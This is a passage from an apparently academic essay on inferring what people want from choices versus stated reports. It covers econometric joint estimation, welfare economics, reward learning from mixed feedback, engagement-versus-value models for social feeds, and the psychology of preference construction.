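Researchers can test the assumption that the weights are shared by also fitting each source separately, with its own β. The separate models always fit at least as well as the joint one, so researchers check whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. If the weights are shared, twice the difference in log-likelihood follows a chi-squared distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of shared weights minus one for μ.

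The rail study concerned a Japanese corridor with 26 trains a day, four of which had high-grade carriages. These four cost no more than the ordinary trains and were always full, and the operator wanted to know how many bus and car travellers it would gain by upgrading more trains. The researchers had data on 255 actual journeys by people with more than one way to travel. They also asked travellers to rank rail, bus and car under hypothetical conditions, such as 13 high-grade trains a day or a rail journey 10 per cent shorter. They used 434 of these answers, all from bus and car passengers.

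Business travellers' actual journeys imply that they would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour on the train or bus. The survey answers imply about 400 yen, and the joint model gives 560. The estimate of μ is 1.33, which is not significantly different from 1. Neither source measures the value of time precisely, so the gap between 1,500 and 400 yen could be chance, but the published log-likelihoods suggest that the weights do differ. The log-likelihoods of the separate models are −149.25 and −271.18, a total of −420.43, while that of the joint model is −427.59. Twice the difference is 14.3. With four shared weights and one μ, a value this large would occur about once in 400 samples if the weights were the same. This calculation treats several answers from one traveller as independent, so it probably overstates the evidence against shared weights, but it does not support sharing them.

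Morikawa and colleagues use the joint model to forecast that 13 high-grade trains a day would add about 289,000 rail journeys a year to the existing 5.4 million, mostly by people who would otherwise drive. They also note that the model closely reproduces the existing totals, but we can learn little about the survey from this match. Each mode has a constant that represents how much travellers like it for reasons other than time and cost. The researchers took these constants from actual journeys, which, as they explain, guarantees that the totals match.

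Later work extended the method from hypothetical choices to ratings. In *Discrete choice models incorporating revealed preferences and psychometric data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and McFadden (2002) treat a feature such as comfort as a hidden variable and use people's ratings of a service as indicators of it, together with data on their choices.

### Cars that were not yet on sale

In *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles* (1999), Brownstone, Bunch and Train wanted to forecast demand for electric, natural-gas and methanol cars in California before most people could buy one. A 1993 postal questionnaire described three vehicles that ran on different fuels, each available in two body types, and asked households which of the six they would buy. It gave details such as price, running cost, range, acceleration and emissions, which the researchers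 varied independently. They received 4,656 usable answers. About 15 months later, interviewers returned to part of the sample, and the researchers matched 607 actual purchases to data on the vehicles.

Some weights are hard to estimate from purchases even for petrol cars. Older cars are dirtier, but they also differ from newer ones in price, size and performance. Purchases alone give pollution a positive weight, which would mean buyers prefer dirtier cars, while the survey gives it a negative weight.

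In the final joint model, the two sources share six weights: price, running cost, acceleration, top speed and two for range. Dividing by the price weight turns the others into amounts of money. For a household with an income of $38,000, the simplest version of each model implies the following:

| Improvement | Worth, from purchases | Worth, from the survey | Worth, from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost lower by 1 cent a mile | $2,240 | $1,510 | $1,730 |
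| One second less to reach 30 mph | $3,820 | $1,270 | $1,510 |
| Top speed higher by 10 mph | $1,450 | $520 | $650 |

Here the test does not reject the shared weights. The log-likelihoods are −1,788.46 for purchases, −7,343.28 for the survey and −9,134.86 for the joint model, so twice the difference is 6.2. With five degrees of freedom, a value this large would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time if the weights were the same. But the test is easy to pass because fast cars tend to have other features in common. Purchases therefore measure the weights on acceleration and top speed very imprecisely, and a wide range of survey weights would have been compatible with them. Brownstone and colleagues acknowledge that this imprecision is part of why they could pool the two sources.

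The researchers also used a single weight for both sources only where the sources agreed. Pollution and all the body types needed a separate weight for each source, so the researchers had to decide which source to believe. They trusted the purchases on body types, because the survey made sports cars and sport utility vehicles look implausibly popular. They suggested that some respondents had picked a sports car in "SP fantasy land", where SP stands for stated preference. On pollution they trusted the survey, because the weight from purchases made no sense. Both decisions are reasonable, but they rest on the researchers' prior knowledge of car buyers. Someone who wants cleaner air could exaggerate the importance of emissions in a survey without consequence, as the researchers point out, and these purchases would not expose the exaggeration.

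The weights for the new fuels are even harder to check, since only the survey contains them. Researchers use surveys to estimate the weights that market data do not show, so they have no market evidence to test those answers against.

Brownstone and colleagues then forecast how a market of 37 new models would divide in 1998. Vehicles that did not run on petrol took 20 per cent of sales in the forecast from the survey alone and 6 per cent in the forecast from the joint model. With a mixed logit model, which lets tastes vary between households, the figures rose to 42 and 18 per cent. The assumed form of the choice model mattered about as much as the decision to include the purchases. μ also rose, from 0.45 in the simple joint model to 1.63 in the mixed one. The survey answers appear much noisier than the purchases in the simple model, but much of that apparent noise turns out to be disagreement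 between households about electric and natural-gas cars, which the mixed model allows for. The researchers consider the joint forecasts more realistic, but the forecasts leave out used cars and the cost of replacing batteries, and the paper does not compare them with later sales.

### Separating beliefs from wants

A survey can also ask people what they expect, which helps separate their beliefs from their wants. Economists usually separate the two by assuming that people's beliefs are correct. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, considers it "hopelessly optimistic" to assume this in general, because people working out the odds face the same inference problems as economists, who often fail to solve them.

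He illustrates the ambiguity with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have read this as a preference for fairness. Manski imagines proposers with one of two aims. The selfish ones maximise their own expected payoff, while the fair-minded ones care equally about both players and maximise the expected product of the two payoffs. He combines each aim with three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. With $12 to divide, the best offers are:

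| Proposer's belief about acceptance | Believed chance that $3 is accepted | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from one half at $0 to certainty at $6 | 75% | $3 | $6 |
| Rises from zero at $0 to certainty at $6 | 33% | $6 | $6 |
| Rises from zero at $0 to certainty at $12 | 25% | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split, so the offer alone does not reveal the proposer's aim. If a proposer who offers $6 also says that $3 would have a 75 per cent chance of being accepted, they are fair-minded. If they say 25 per cent, they are selfish. If they say 33 per cent, we still can't tell, because both kinds of proposer would offer $6 with that belief. Asking about beliefs therefore identifies the preferences of only some people. In the gym example, asking would show whether someone who keeps setting out doesn't mind the journey or hasn't noticed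 how bad the bus has become, as long as they report the belief they act on.

Economists could make similar use of questions about education. In Manski's review of that research, some studies assume that students expect the average income of earlier graduates, and others that students know how income depends on their own ability. If students actually ignore their ability when predicting their earnings, a researcher who makes the second assumption may find little relation between their choices and the returns they supposedly expect, and conclude that they don't care about money. Asking students what they expect to earn would replace the assumption with data.

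Since the early 1990s, surveys have asked people for the probability that they will lose their job, become a victim of crime or earn a given income. The evidence that such answers can be taken at face value is incomplete. Manski proposes letting people give a range of probabilities when they are unsure, and his later review describes research that questions whether people have well-defined probabilities and report them accurately. A proposer in the ultimatum game might also have a motive to mislead, since someone who wants to seem fair-minded could offer half and falsely claim to believe that $3 would probably have been enough.

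### Saving for heirs or for care

Retired people in the United States often spend less of their savings than simple economic models predict. They may want to leave money to their children, or they may fear needing long-term care and having to rely on Medicaid, the public programme that pays for care once people have used up most of their own money. Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2011) tried to separate these motives in *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?*. They explain in an earlier version of the paper that either motive, if strong, can account equally well for low spending.

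A dollar in a savings account can pay for care if its owner falls ill or go to heirs if they don't, so saving more always increases the money available for both. Someone who saves only for their children could therefore have the same bank balance as someone who saves only from fear of public care. In their survey, the researchers asked people to imagine money without this flexibility. Respondents divided a sum between a bequest and a locked box that could pay only for long-term care, with boxes of $100,000 and $250,000. The first kind of saver would leave the box empty, and the second would fill it.

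The investment company Vanguard funded the survey, which ran on an internet panel in September 2006. After screening by age, wealth and household type, Ameriks and colleagues had 1,085 responses. They removed 147 that contained errors or implausible answers, including five from people who reversed their allocation between the two boxes. Of the remaining 938 respondents, they used the 498 who were single to estimate a model of saving in retirement. The model includes parameters for aversion to public care and for the wish to leave a bequest.

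In a pilot survey, people said they would on average give up $143,000 of their estate to be in a private care home rather than a Medicaid one, although they expected to need only about 25 months of care at $48,300 a year, or roughly $100,000. The final survey also showed a strong aversion to public care. In the estimated model, people want to leave money to heirs, but this desire weakens fairly quickly as the estate grows, so a good deal of saving comes from concern about care. However, other economists, using different models and data, have estimated a bequest motive strong enough to explain most of the saving by itself.

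Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2015), in *Long Term Care Utility and Long Term Care Insurance*, describe questions like these as adding "unobserved contingent strategies" to the data. People have plans for situations most of them will never face, and an interviewer can ask about those plans directly. The estimates depend on people actually having such plans and reporting them accurately. A healthy person of 65 may not know what they would want after a year in a nursing home, and may exaggerate their dislike of Medicaid when doing so has no consequences for them.

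Only 14.3 per cent of the households in the sample included someone with long-term care insurance. Ameriks and colleagues take this as a sign that most people would have to pay high private costs if they needed care, as their model assumes. But one might expect people who would give up $143,000 to avoid a public nursing home to insure themselves more often. The low take-up could mean that they think the available policies are poor value, or that they dislike Medicaid less than they say.

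### Demonstrations and comparisons

Machine-learning researchers have adopted a similar method for other kinds of data. In 2020, Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan suggested that a learner could interpret many kinds of feedback as reward-rational choices. On this view, a person giving feedback chooses from a set of options and is more likely to choose those with higher reward, as in the softmax rule. The set is explicit when someone compares two clips, but implicit when someone demonstrates a task, because they choose one path from all those they could have taken. Similarly, someone who presses a robot's stop button chooses to have it stop rather than carry on.

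The learner has to know which options the person was choosing from. If the gym-goer takes the bus without realising there is a cycle path, a learner that includes cycling among the options will conclude that the gym-goer dislikes cycling. With the right set of options, each piece of feedback has a likelihood under any given reward function, and the learner can combine likelihoods from different sources as econometricians do.

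Most early algorithms of this kind combined only demonstrations and comparisons. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) cites Borja Ibarz and co-authors (2018), Malayandi Palan and co-authors (2019) and Erdem Bıyık and co-authors (2022), and describes these methods as mostly starting from demonstrations and then refining the result with comparisons. This order is practical because a comparison between two attempts carries at most one bit of information, so learning a task from comparisons alone can take a great many of them. A single good demonstration shows roughly how to succeed, and comparisons can then cover situations that the demonstrator never entered.

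MAVRL combines four kinds of feedback at once:

P(R | feedback) ∝ P(R) × P(demonstrations | R) × P(comparisons | R) × P(ratings | R) × P(stops | R)

Here P(R) is the probability the learner gives to a reward function before it sees any feedback. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of log-likelihoods, as in joint estimation. Demonstrations follow the softmax rule for action values, and comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model. Under the model for ratings, a person judges the total reward of an attempt with some noise and then assigns it a grade, and the boundaries between grades need not be evenly spaced. The model for stops makes intervention more likely as the system's mistakes accumulate. Exact calculation is too slow for most tasks, so Baur and colleagues train a neural network to give each state and action an average reward and a measure of uncertainty.

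They tested the method on three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks, which involve swinging up a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). In each grid world, the learner had one demonstration, 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stop signals. The researchers trained a policy on the learned reward and scored it by the true reward, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward. The averages over ten runs were:

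| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

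The combination did best or tied for best on four tasks, but on LunarLander, demonstrations alone clearly beat it. Part of its advantage came from having more feedback in total. With the total held fixed, combinations still matched or beat the best single type on the control tasks, but in the grid worlds a single informative type often did better than a mixture of several.

A policy can score highly even when the learned reward is wrong. For the grid worlds, Baur and colleagues also measured how far the learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that ignores potential shaping, units and added constants, and is zero when the rewards otherwise match. In the cliff world, the distance was between 0.593 and 0.651 with a single type of feedback, and 0.481 with all four types combined. The combined policy scored 100, the same as one trained on the true reward, although the learned reward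 was still far from the true one. The experiment used so little feedback that it doesn't show what unlimited data would achieve.

The gap matters less if the learned reward still works when conditions change. To test this, the researchers kept each learned reward, altered the environment and trained new policies. In the cliff and trap worlds, where they made the effects of actions more random, rewards learned from all four types held up better than rewards learned from only one.

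### When the two sources disagree

Joint estimation and MAVRL both assume that every source expresses the same reward function through a link whose form the researcher knows. Baur and colleagues tested the effect of getting some details of that link wrong, by making the simulated feedback noisier than the learner assumed or by changing how readily the simulated supervisor pressed the stop button. In these experiments, the learner could compensate for unreliable reports but not for unreliable behaviour. When comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted in this way, the combined method kept at least 90 per cent of its score in the cliff and sparse-reward worlds. When demonstrations were corrupted, its score fell to 38 in one and 50 in the other.

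Most of these errors were about the amount of noise, which corresponds to a wrong value of μ. None resembles a survey in which people's answers consistently show two thirds of their true price weight. The researchers generated all the feedback synthetically from the same true reward, using the kinds of rule that the learner assumes. The results therefore show how much the learner gains from several sources if those sources share a reward. Testing whether people's actions and answers share one requires experiments with people, which Baur and colleagues leave to future work.

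Econometricians have evidence on whether reports and behaviour measure the same preferences, because their test of shared weights can fail. But the test compares the two sources only with each other. If advertising makes people overvalue a brand, they will probably overvalue it both in the shop and in the survey. The weights will then agree, and the test will not detect the mistake.

When the weights disagree, the convention is to favour behaviour. Brownstone and colleagues take the scale of the market data as the correct one, and Morikawa and colleagues forecast with the market equation because they want to predict what people will actually do. This makes sense for a railway or a car manufacturer. A smoker who buys cigarettes every day but privately says he wants to stop would also fail the test, since smoking would have a positive weight in his purchases and a negative one in his answers.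 A tobacco company forecasting its sales should rely on the purchases, but his doctor wants to know whether he would be better off without cigarettes, and the forecasting convention gives no reason to prefer his purchases to his answers for that purpose.

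## The case that considered reports should correct choices

When a smoker says in a calm moment that he wants to stop, his doctor takes that as his aim and his daily smoking as a failure to achieve it. Several economists and computer scientists have tried to turn this practice into a method. They look for reports or conditions in which people are likely to be right about what they want, and use these to reinterpret the rest of what people do, without trusting every report over every choice.

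### Inferring a mistake from a belief

Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, argue that choices can reveal a person's mistakes as well as their preferences. The researcher starts with a setting where the person's goal is obvious, infers the person's beliefs from their choices, and uses those beliefs to interpret choices where the goal is less clear.

Their example is a woman who bets on a coin. One bet pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and the other pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. With a fair coin the first bet is better, since it has the same top prize and a higher bottom one, and she picks it when she has seen no flips. After three heads in a row, she picks the second. If a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must think tails is now "due", a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. If she wants the highest average winnings,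 she must put the chance of tails above 54 per cent.

Now she bets for fruit, again after three heads. She prefers a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. This makes no sense for someone who knows the coin is fair, because the second bet offers the same chance of each fruit and more of it. But she expects tails, so she is giving up a piece of fruit for what she thinks is a better chance of oranges, which means she must like oranges more than apples.

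If we know her mistake, we can also tell when she would be better off without the option she prefers. Suppose she can bet on either the old coin or a new one, but the lower prize in each bet is a dollar less with the new coin. With the old coin she would take the bad bet, worth $102.50 on average, and with the new coin she would take the good bet, worth $104.50 on average. She may still ask for the old coin because she thinks she can predict it.

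Outside such contrived examples, it is often easier to ask people what they believe. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) consider investors who trade too often for their own financial good, which may be because they enjoy trading or because they think they are outsmarting the market. Investors who say they expect to lose money are paying for a hobby, while those who say they expect to gain are making a mistake by their own standards. Manski similarly used stated beliefs to separate selfish from fair-minded proposers, but an investor's stated expectation of gain also gives a reason to overrule the choice.

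People can also be wrong about their own future wants. Kőszegi and Rabin cite an experiment by Giordano and co-authors, who asked long-term heroin users to put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute, using real money and real drugs. Users in withdrawal offered significantly more than users who had just had a dose, even though the dose on offer, its timing and the condition they would be in when they received it were the same. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that even experienced addicts underestimate cravings when they are not having them. This helps to explain why someone might start smoking by mistake, but it also casts doubt on the idea that calm judgement is the better guide, because the calmer users were the ones who misjudged what they would want.

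The coin example also assumes that the woman values money equally whether the coin lands heads or tails. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that one could instead call her perfectly rational and say she likes betting on tails after heads. They prefer the gambler's fallacy as an explanation because it predicts how she will bet on other coins and for other prizes, whereas the special tastes have to be added after each observation. That is a good scientific reason, but the claim that she is making a mistake remains a normative assumption.

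### Discarding choices made under bad conditions

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge welfare by people's choices, without claims about what people truly want, and ask which choices should count. They describe each choice by the options available and the conditions in which the person chooses, such as the timing, the wording or the default. An option x is unambiguously better than y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

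This criterion never overrules a person's choices, but it often doesn't settle which option is better. The smoker buys cigarettes in the shop and accepts a treatment for his craving at the doctor's, so neither smoking nor stopping is unambiguously better for him. To settle such cases, Bernheim and Rangel discard choices that people make without correctly understanding their options. In one of their examples, a man picks x when someone describes two options aloud and y when part of the description is in writing. If we then learn that the room was dark, or that he is blind, we should go by his choice of x. In another, we do not infer that American visitors to Britain want to be run over when they look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right.

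Bernheim and Rangel give self-reports a limited role. If someone calls a choice a mistake because they overlooked or misunderstood something, they accept this as a possible reason to discard the choice. They then use the person's other choices to judge what is better for that person. A gym-goer who says "I wish I hadn't set out, I didn't know the bus was cancelled" has given such a reason. One who says "I should have gone, I was lazy" probably has not, since they understood the options.

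The smoker's regret sounds more like the second case. But in earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued from neuroscience that repeated drug use disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when cues associated with the drug are present. If a shop counter full of cigarettes is such a cue, the smoker's purchases rest on a faulty forecast, his doctor should go by the choices he makes away from the counter, and stopping is unambiguously better. Without the neuroscience, his purchases would count as much as his visit to the doctor.

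In some cases there may be no sound choices left to rely on. For people with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of otherwise similar people whose judgement is intact. Those choices may be the best available guide, but using them assumes that the two groups are similar, which would need to be shown.

### Whether economists should use anything but choices

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer would exclude both the investors' answers and the evidence from neuroscience. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), they argue that economics is about what people choose, given their options and incentives, and that how people choose is a matter for psychology. Psychological findings may inspire an economic model, but only choices can count as evidence for or against it. On this view, a utility function is a compact description of choices, and economists have no use for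 the claim that someone chose x but would have been better off with y.

Part of the appeal of this rule is that it restrains economists. Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledge a common worry that economists who are allowed to call choices mistaken will become arrogant about telling people what makes them happy. They reply that economists already tell people which policies make them better off, based on a single theory of human nature and a single source of data. They don't think it is modest to keep doing this while refusing to consider mistakes.

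They also prove a theorem that holds even if nobody ever makes a mistake. Let h(x|X) be how happy a person is with outcome x after choosing it from the menu X. A rational person picks the outcome with the highest h(x|X) from each menu. Adding 100 to the happiness of every outcome on one menu changes none of these choices, but it may make that menu the best one for the person to face. Any record of choices is therefore compatible with any menu being the best one. Choices leave one number undetermined for each menu, much as potential shaping leaves one free for each state.

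Economists normally remove this freedom by assuming that an outcome brings the same happiness whatever other options were available. This is usually sensible. It rules out, for example, a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death but would have been happier if death had been the only option. But someone who always shares her money when she can may enjoy giving, or she may give only out of guilt and wish that nobody had offered her the chance. Letting her choose whether to have the chance doesn't reveal which, because if she gives out of guilt, she would feel just as guilty about declining the chance, since that would also be refusing to share.

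When people divide money with an anonymous stranger, most choose $11 for themselves and $25 for the stranger over $10 each, so they do not seem to mind coming out behind. But when Loewenstein and co-authors asked people how satisfied they would be with possible settlements of a dispute, they reported less satisfaction when the other side received more and their own share stayed the same. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that both findings could be accurate. People may dislike having less than others but dislike hurting others even more. Their envy would then show up in their answers but not in their choices.

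Schipper, an economist at the University of California, Davis, similarly argues against Gul and Pesendorfer that even standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal. Gul and Pesendorfer could respond that they are not trying to measure happiness. Their position would then be consistent, but it would be no more useful to the smoker's doctor than the forecasters' preference for market data.

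Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, accept that choices can mismeasure welfare when people care about the act of choosing, but conclude that ratings of happiness and satisfaction do not capture all of it either. Many economists now use a mixture of evidence. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes a growing practice of modelling both people's welfare and the forces that lead them into unwise decisions. Researchers sometimes count among these forces preferences that they judge irrelevant to welfare, and Gul and Pesendorfer's rule would prevent that kind of discretion.

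### One trusted report as an anchor

Companies that recommend posts and videos have enormous amounts of choice data but much the same problem. People click on things to find out what they are, reply to posts that anger them and watch videos they would rather resist. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose choosing one signal, which they call the anchor, whose relation to value the designer is willing to assume, and interpreting all the others through it. On Twitter they used "See less often", a control that users could press on a notification about a post, and assumed that nobody presses it on something they value.

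A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose people flag only posts they do not value, and flag 20 per cent of those. If they flag 10 per cent of all posts, half of all posts must be unvalued. Suppose also that they clicked on 60 per cent of the flagged posts and 70 per cent of all posts, and that whether someone flags an unvalued post has nothing to do with whether they clicked on it. The flagged posts are then a fair sample of the unvalued ones, so people clicked on 60 per cent of those too:

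clicked and unvalued = 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30
clicked and valued = 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40
share of clicked posts that people valued = 0.40 / 0.70 = 57%

If people flag 25 per cent of unvalued posts instead, only 40 per cent of posts are unvalued, and the share of clicked posts that people valued rises to 66 per cent. The records of clicks and flags fit both flagging rates equally well, as they do any rate from about 13 to 100 per cent. The share is therefore only partially identified, and could be anywhere from 36 to 91 per cent.

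The same records still show that a click lowers by one seventh the chance that a post is unvalued, whatever the flagging rate, for instance from 50 to 43 per cent or from 40 to 34. A company can therefore use clicks to rank posts without knowing the rate, but it can't tell whether most of what it shows people is worth their time.

The full method allows for many behaviours that depend on one another. Milli and colleagues represent them in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow runs from each variable to those that depend on it directly. A hidden variable V is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if not. Arrows run from V to clicking, replying, sharing and every other behaviour except looking at the notifications tab, which people do for many reasons. "See less often" depends on V and also on whether the user looked at the tab, clicked on the notification or opened it from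 their phone's home screen.

The method requires three conditions on the anchor, A:

- A carries information about value whatever else the user did, so P(A = 1) differs between V = 1 and V = 0 for every combination of the other behaviours.
- No other behaviour depends on A. This is plausible for a control that people normally press last.
- Once someone has pressed the control, the behaviours that A depends on give no further information about value. A press after a click means the same as a press without one.

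Under these conditions, four quantities together identify the probability that a user values an item given everything they did. They are the observed frequency of each combination of behaviours, the overall share of valued items, the share of flagged items that people value, and how often people look, click and open when they do and do not value an item. Each combination of looking, clicking and opening has four unknown probabilities, since an item can be flagged or not and valued or not. The assumption about the anchor gives one of them, and subtraction from the known totals gives the other three. Each combination then has its own flagging rate, instead of the single 20 per cent in the simplified case.

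Only the first quantity comes directly from the data. Milli and colleagues set the share of valued notifications to one half and the share of flagged notifications that people value to zero. To estimate how people click on notifications they value and on those they don't, they compared notifications Twitter sent at random with ones its algorithm selected, and assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the selected ones. They call this step a heuristic and caution, with good reason, that an algorithm trained to attract clicks may attract more of them without providing anything more valuable.

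They fitted the model to three days of notifications, covering millions of users. A simple version, which treated all the behaviours as independent given value, mostly produced impossible negative probabilities. Another version had a realistic structure but no arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often". The estimated probabilities that a user valued a notification, starting from one half, were:

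| What the user did | Without those arrows | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it in the notifications tab | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opened it from the home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Followed a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Without the arrows, most kinds of engagement appear to be evidence that people did not value the notification, because people often click on something to find out what it is before deciding that they want less of it. We can reproduce the effect in the simplified case. Suppose half of all posts are unvalued, people click on half of those, and they flag 30 per cent of the unvalued posts they clicked on but only 10 per cent of the unvalued posts they didn't. They still flag 10 per cent of all posts, but they have now clicked on 75 per cent of the flagged ones. If they click on 70 per cent of all posts, they value 64 per cent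 of the posts they click on. A designer who assumes that flagging is independent of clicking among unvalued posts would calculate 46 per cent. Because people value 50 per cent of all posts, the designer would wrongly conclude that a click is evidence against value.

The full model also captured distinctions that a designer might have missed. Spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from the home screen (0.91), but much weaker evidence if they had clicked on it while already in the app (0.64).

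Milli and colleagues judge the full model by whether such results are reasonable. They do not report whether it increased engagement, because the point of the method is that engagement and value differ. But they added the missing arrows partly because the earlier results were unreasonable, so the reasonable results that followed are weak confirmation. The data did support the arrows independently, since people were more likely to press "See less often" after clicking or opening. A stronger test, which they suggest but do not carry out, would compare the model's estimates with what users say in surveys about the content they value.

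The choice of anchor also needs evidence. Milli and colleagues note that people used "Favourite" to bookmark posts or end a conversation as well as to show approval, which makes it a less reliable positive anchor than it seems. "See less often" is harder to misread, though someone might press it on a post they valued because they had seen enough of the subject.

### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

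In a later study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) asked Twitter users about individual posts. They compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each user with the most recent posts from the accounts the user followed. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected for them.

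The researchers then worked out what a feed would contain if it ranked posts by users' stated preferences. It had less anger, partisanship and hostility, but risked reinforcing echo chambers. Nobody used such a feed for weeks and then said whether it had improved their life, so the study shows how the content would change but not how people would respond to it. The echo chamber risk also complicates the case for trusting reports, because someone may sincerely say that they want fewer posts from their opponents, then decide on further thought that they ought to know what their opponents think.

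### What reflection adds

Quick ratings leave no room for this kind of further thought, so *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) presents a system that helps people work out what they want while it learns from them. A participant names a value, such as respectfulness, and comments on several varied examples of a machine's behaviour. A language model suggests which features the participant seems to be relying on and proposes others to consider. The participant accepts or rejects each suggestion and explains why. The system then asks about the example it is least sure of, and uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour on the participant's behalf.

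The researchers tested the system in two studies. In one, 21 participants judged whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully as it picked apples in a small grid where four workers each owned an orchard. In the other, nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. Each participant talked to the system and then labelled 50 scenarios used to test its judgements. The system was 9 to 12 per cent more accurate than a version that also saw people's comments on examples but did not prompt them to reflect.

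Reflection can add information that a label lacks. Suppose a participant labels it disrespectful when the worker takes apples from someone else's orchard. They may object to any taking, or only to taking from an owner who has few apples left. The label fits both rules, but asking about a full orchard distinguishes them. If the participant hadn't considered the difference before, the question also helps them form a view.

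For the same reason, we can't be sure what the gain in accuracy means. Participants labelled the scenarios after the conversation, so they may have applied distinctions that the language model had just suggested. The system would then predict their labels better partly because it had influenced them. Labels from before the conversation would help to measure that influence, but they would not show which set of labels was right, since reflection is meant to change some answers.

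Blair and colleagues' procedure returns to the examples until the participant says their view is stable, although the studies allowed only one round. A stable view may still depend on the questions that led to it. A participant might settle on a rule about ownership if a language model asks first about property, but on a rule about sharing if it asks first about need. The smoker could also reach a different conclusion after an hour of questions about his children than after an hour about the few pleasures left in his day.

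Letting the smoker decide which of these conclusions to keep runs into a problem that Bernheim and Rangel find in a similar proposal for choices. If people choose between their own conflicting choices, they make the new choice under particular conditions too, and it may conflict with another choice at a higher level, so there is no logical stopping point. If the smoker decides in advance whether his calm or his craving self should prevail, he decides while calm, so his decision can't show that calm is the better condition to decide in. Further reflection has the same problem, though it may still expose a factual error or a consideration that he would not want to ignore.

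In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden question whether such a procedure has anything to uncover. They criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct the underlying preferences. They argue that this approach assumes a rational agent with coherent preferences exists inside each person, obscured by psychology, and they find this assumption implausible.

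### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, extend this doubt to machines that learn what people want. They argue that people construct their preferences from more basic reasons and values, and that these preferences change over time and between contexts. People may also hold values that they cannot measure against each other. A reward function always implies a rate of exchange between, say, the smoker's health and his independence. If he has no such rate, neither his choices nor his considered reports can identify one.

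Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that learning a reward is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. Choosing a bus route is probably one. For a general assistant, they propose that designers aim at the standards appropriate to its role, which everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on. A good doctor, for example, can tell the smoker the risks, offer treatment if he wants it and respect his refusal without having to discover his complete reward function.

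Such standards are useful when a person's wants remain uncertain, but people disagree about them too. Some would want the doctor to bring up smoking at every visit, and others only when the patient does. To settle on a standard, the designers would have to ask people what they think a good assistant should do, and decide how much weight to give answers that might change on reflection.

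## The case that stated preferences are constructed when people are asked

Many psychologists doubt that an answer always reflects a preference that existed before the question, as joint estimation and considered reflection both assume. On their view, a gym-goer has no figure in mind for how much the bus ride bothers them. When an interviewer asks, they put one together from the wording of the question, the other options or a number they happen to have seen. Psychologists call this the construction of preference.

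The claim that people construct preferences when asked is a stronger objection to self-reports than the claim that they lie or make mistakes. Someone who knows how people lie can infer the truth from their answers. But if people form a preference only when asked, there is no earlier preference to infer, and even unlimited data would identify only how they respond to questions. Purchases would be little better as evidence, since shoppers also decide in front of a particular shelf and price tag.

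### Prices and choices that disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, offered 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets in which one bet had the better chance of winning and the other had the bigger prize. The students chose one bet from each pair and later put a price on every bet separately. They often chose the bet with the better chance of winning but put a higher price on the one with the bigger prize.

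Suppose a student is offered two bets, one that pays $10 nine times in ten and another that pays $90 one time in ten. He chooses the first, then prices it at $8 and the second at $12. His choice implies that he values the first bet more, but his prices imply the opposite. No reward function fits both answers if the reporting model treats choosing and pricing alike.

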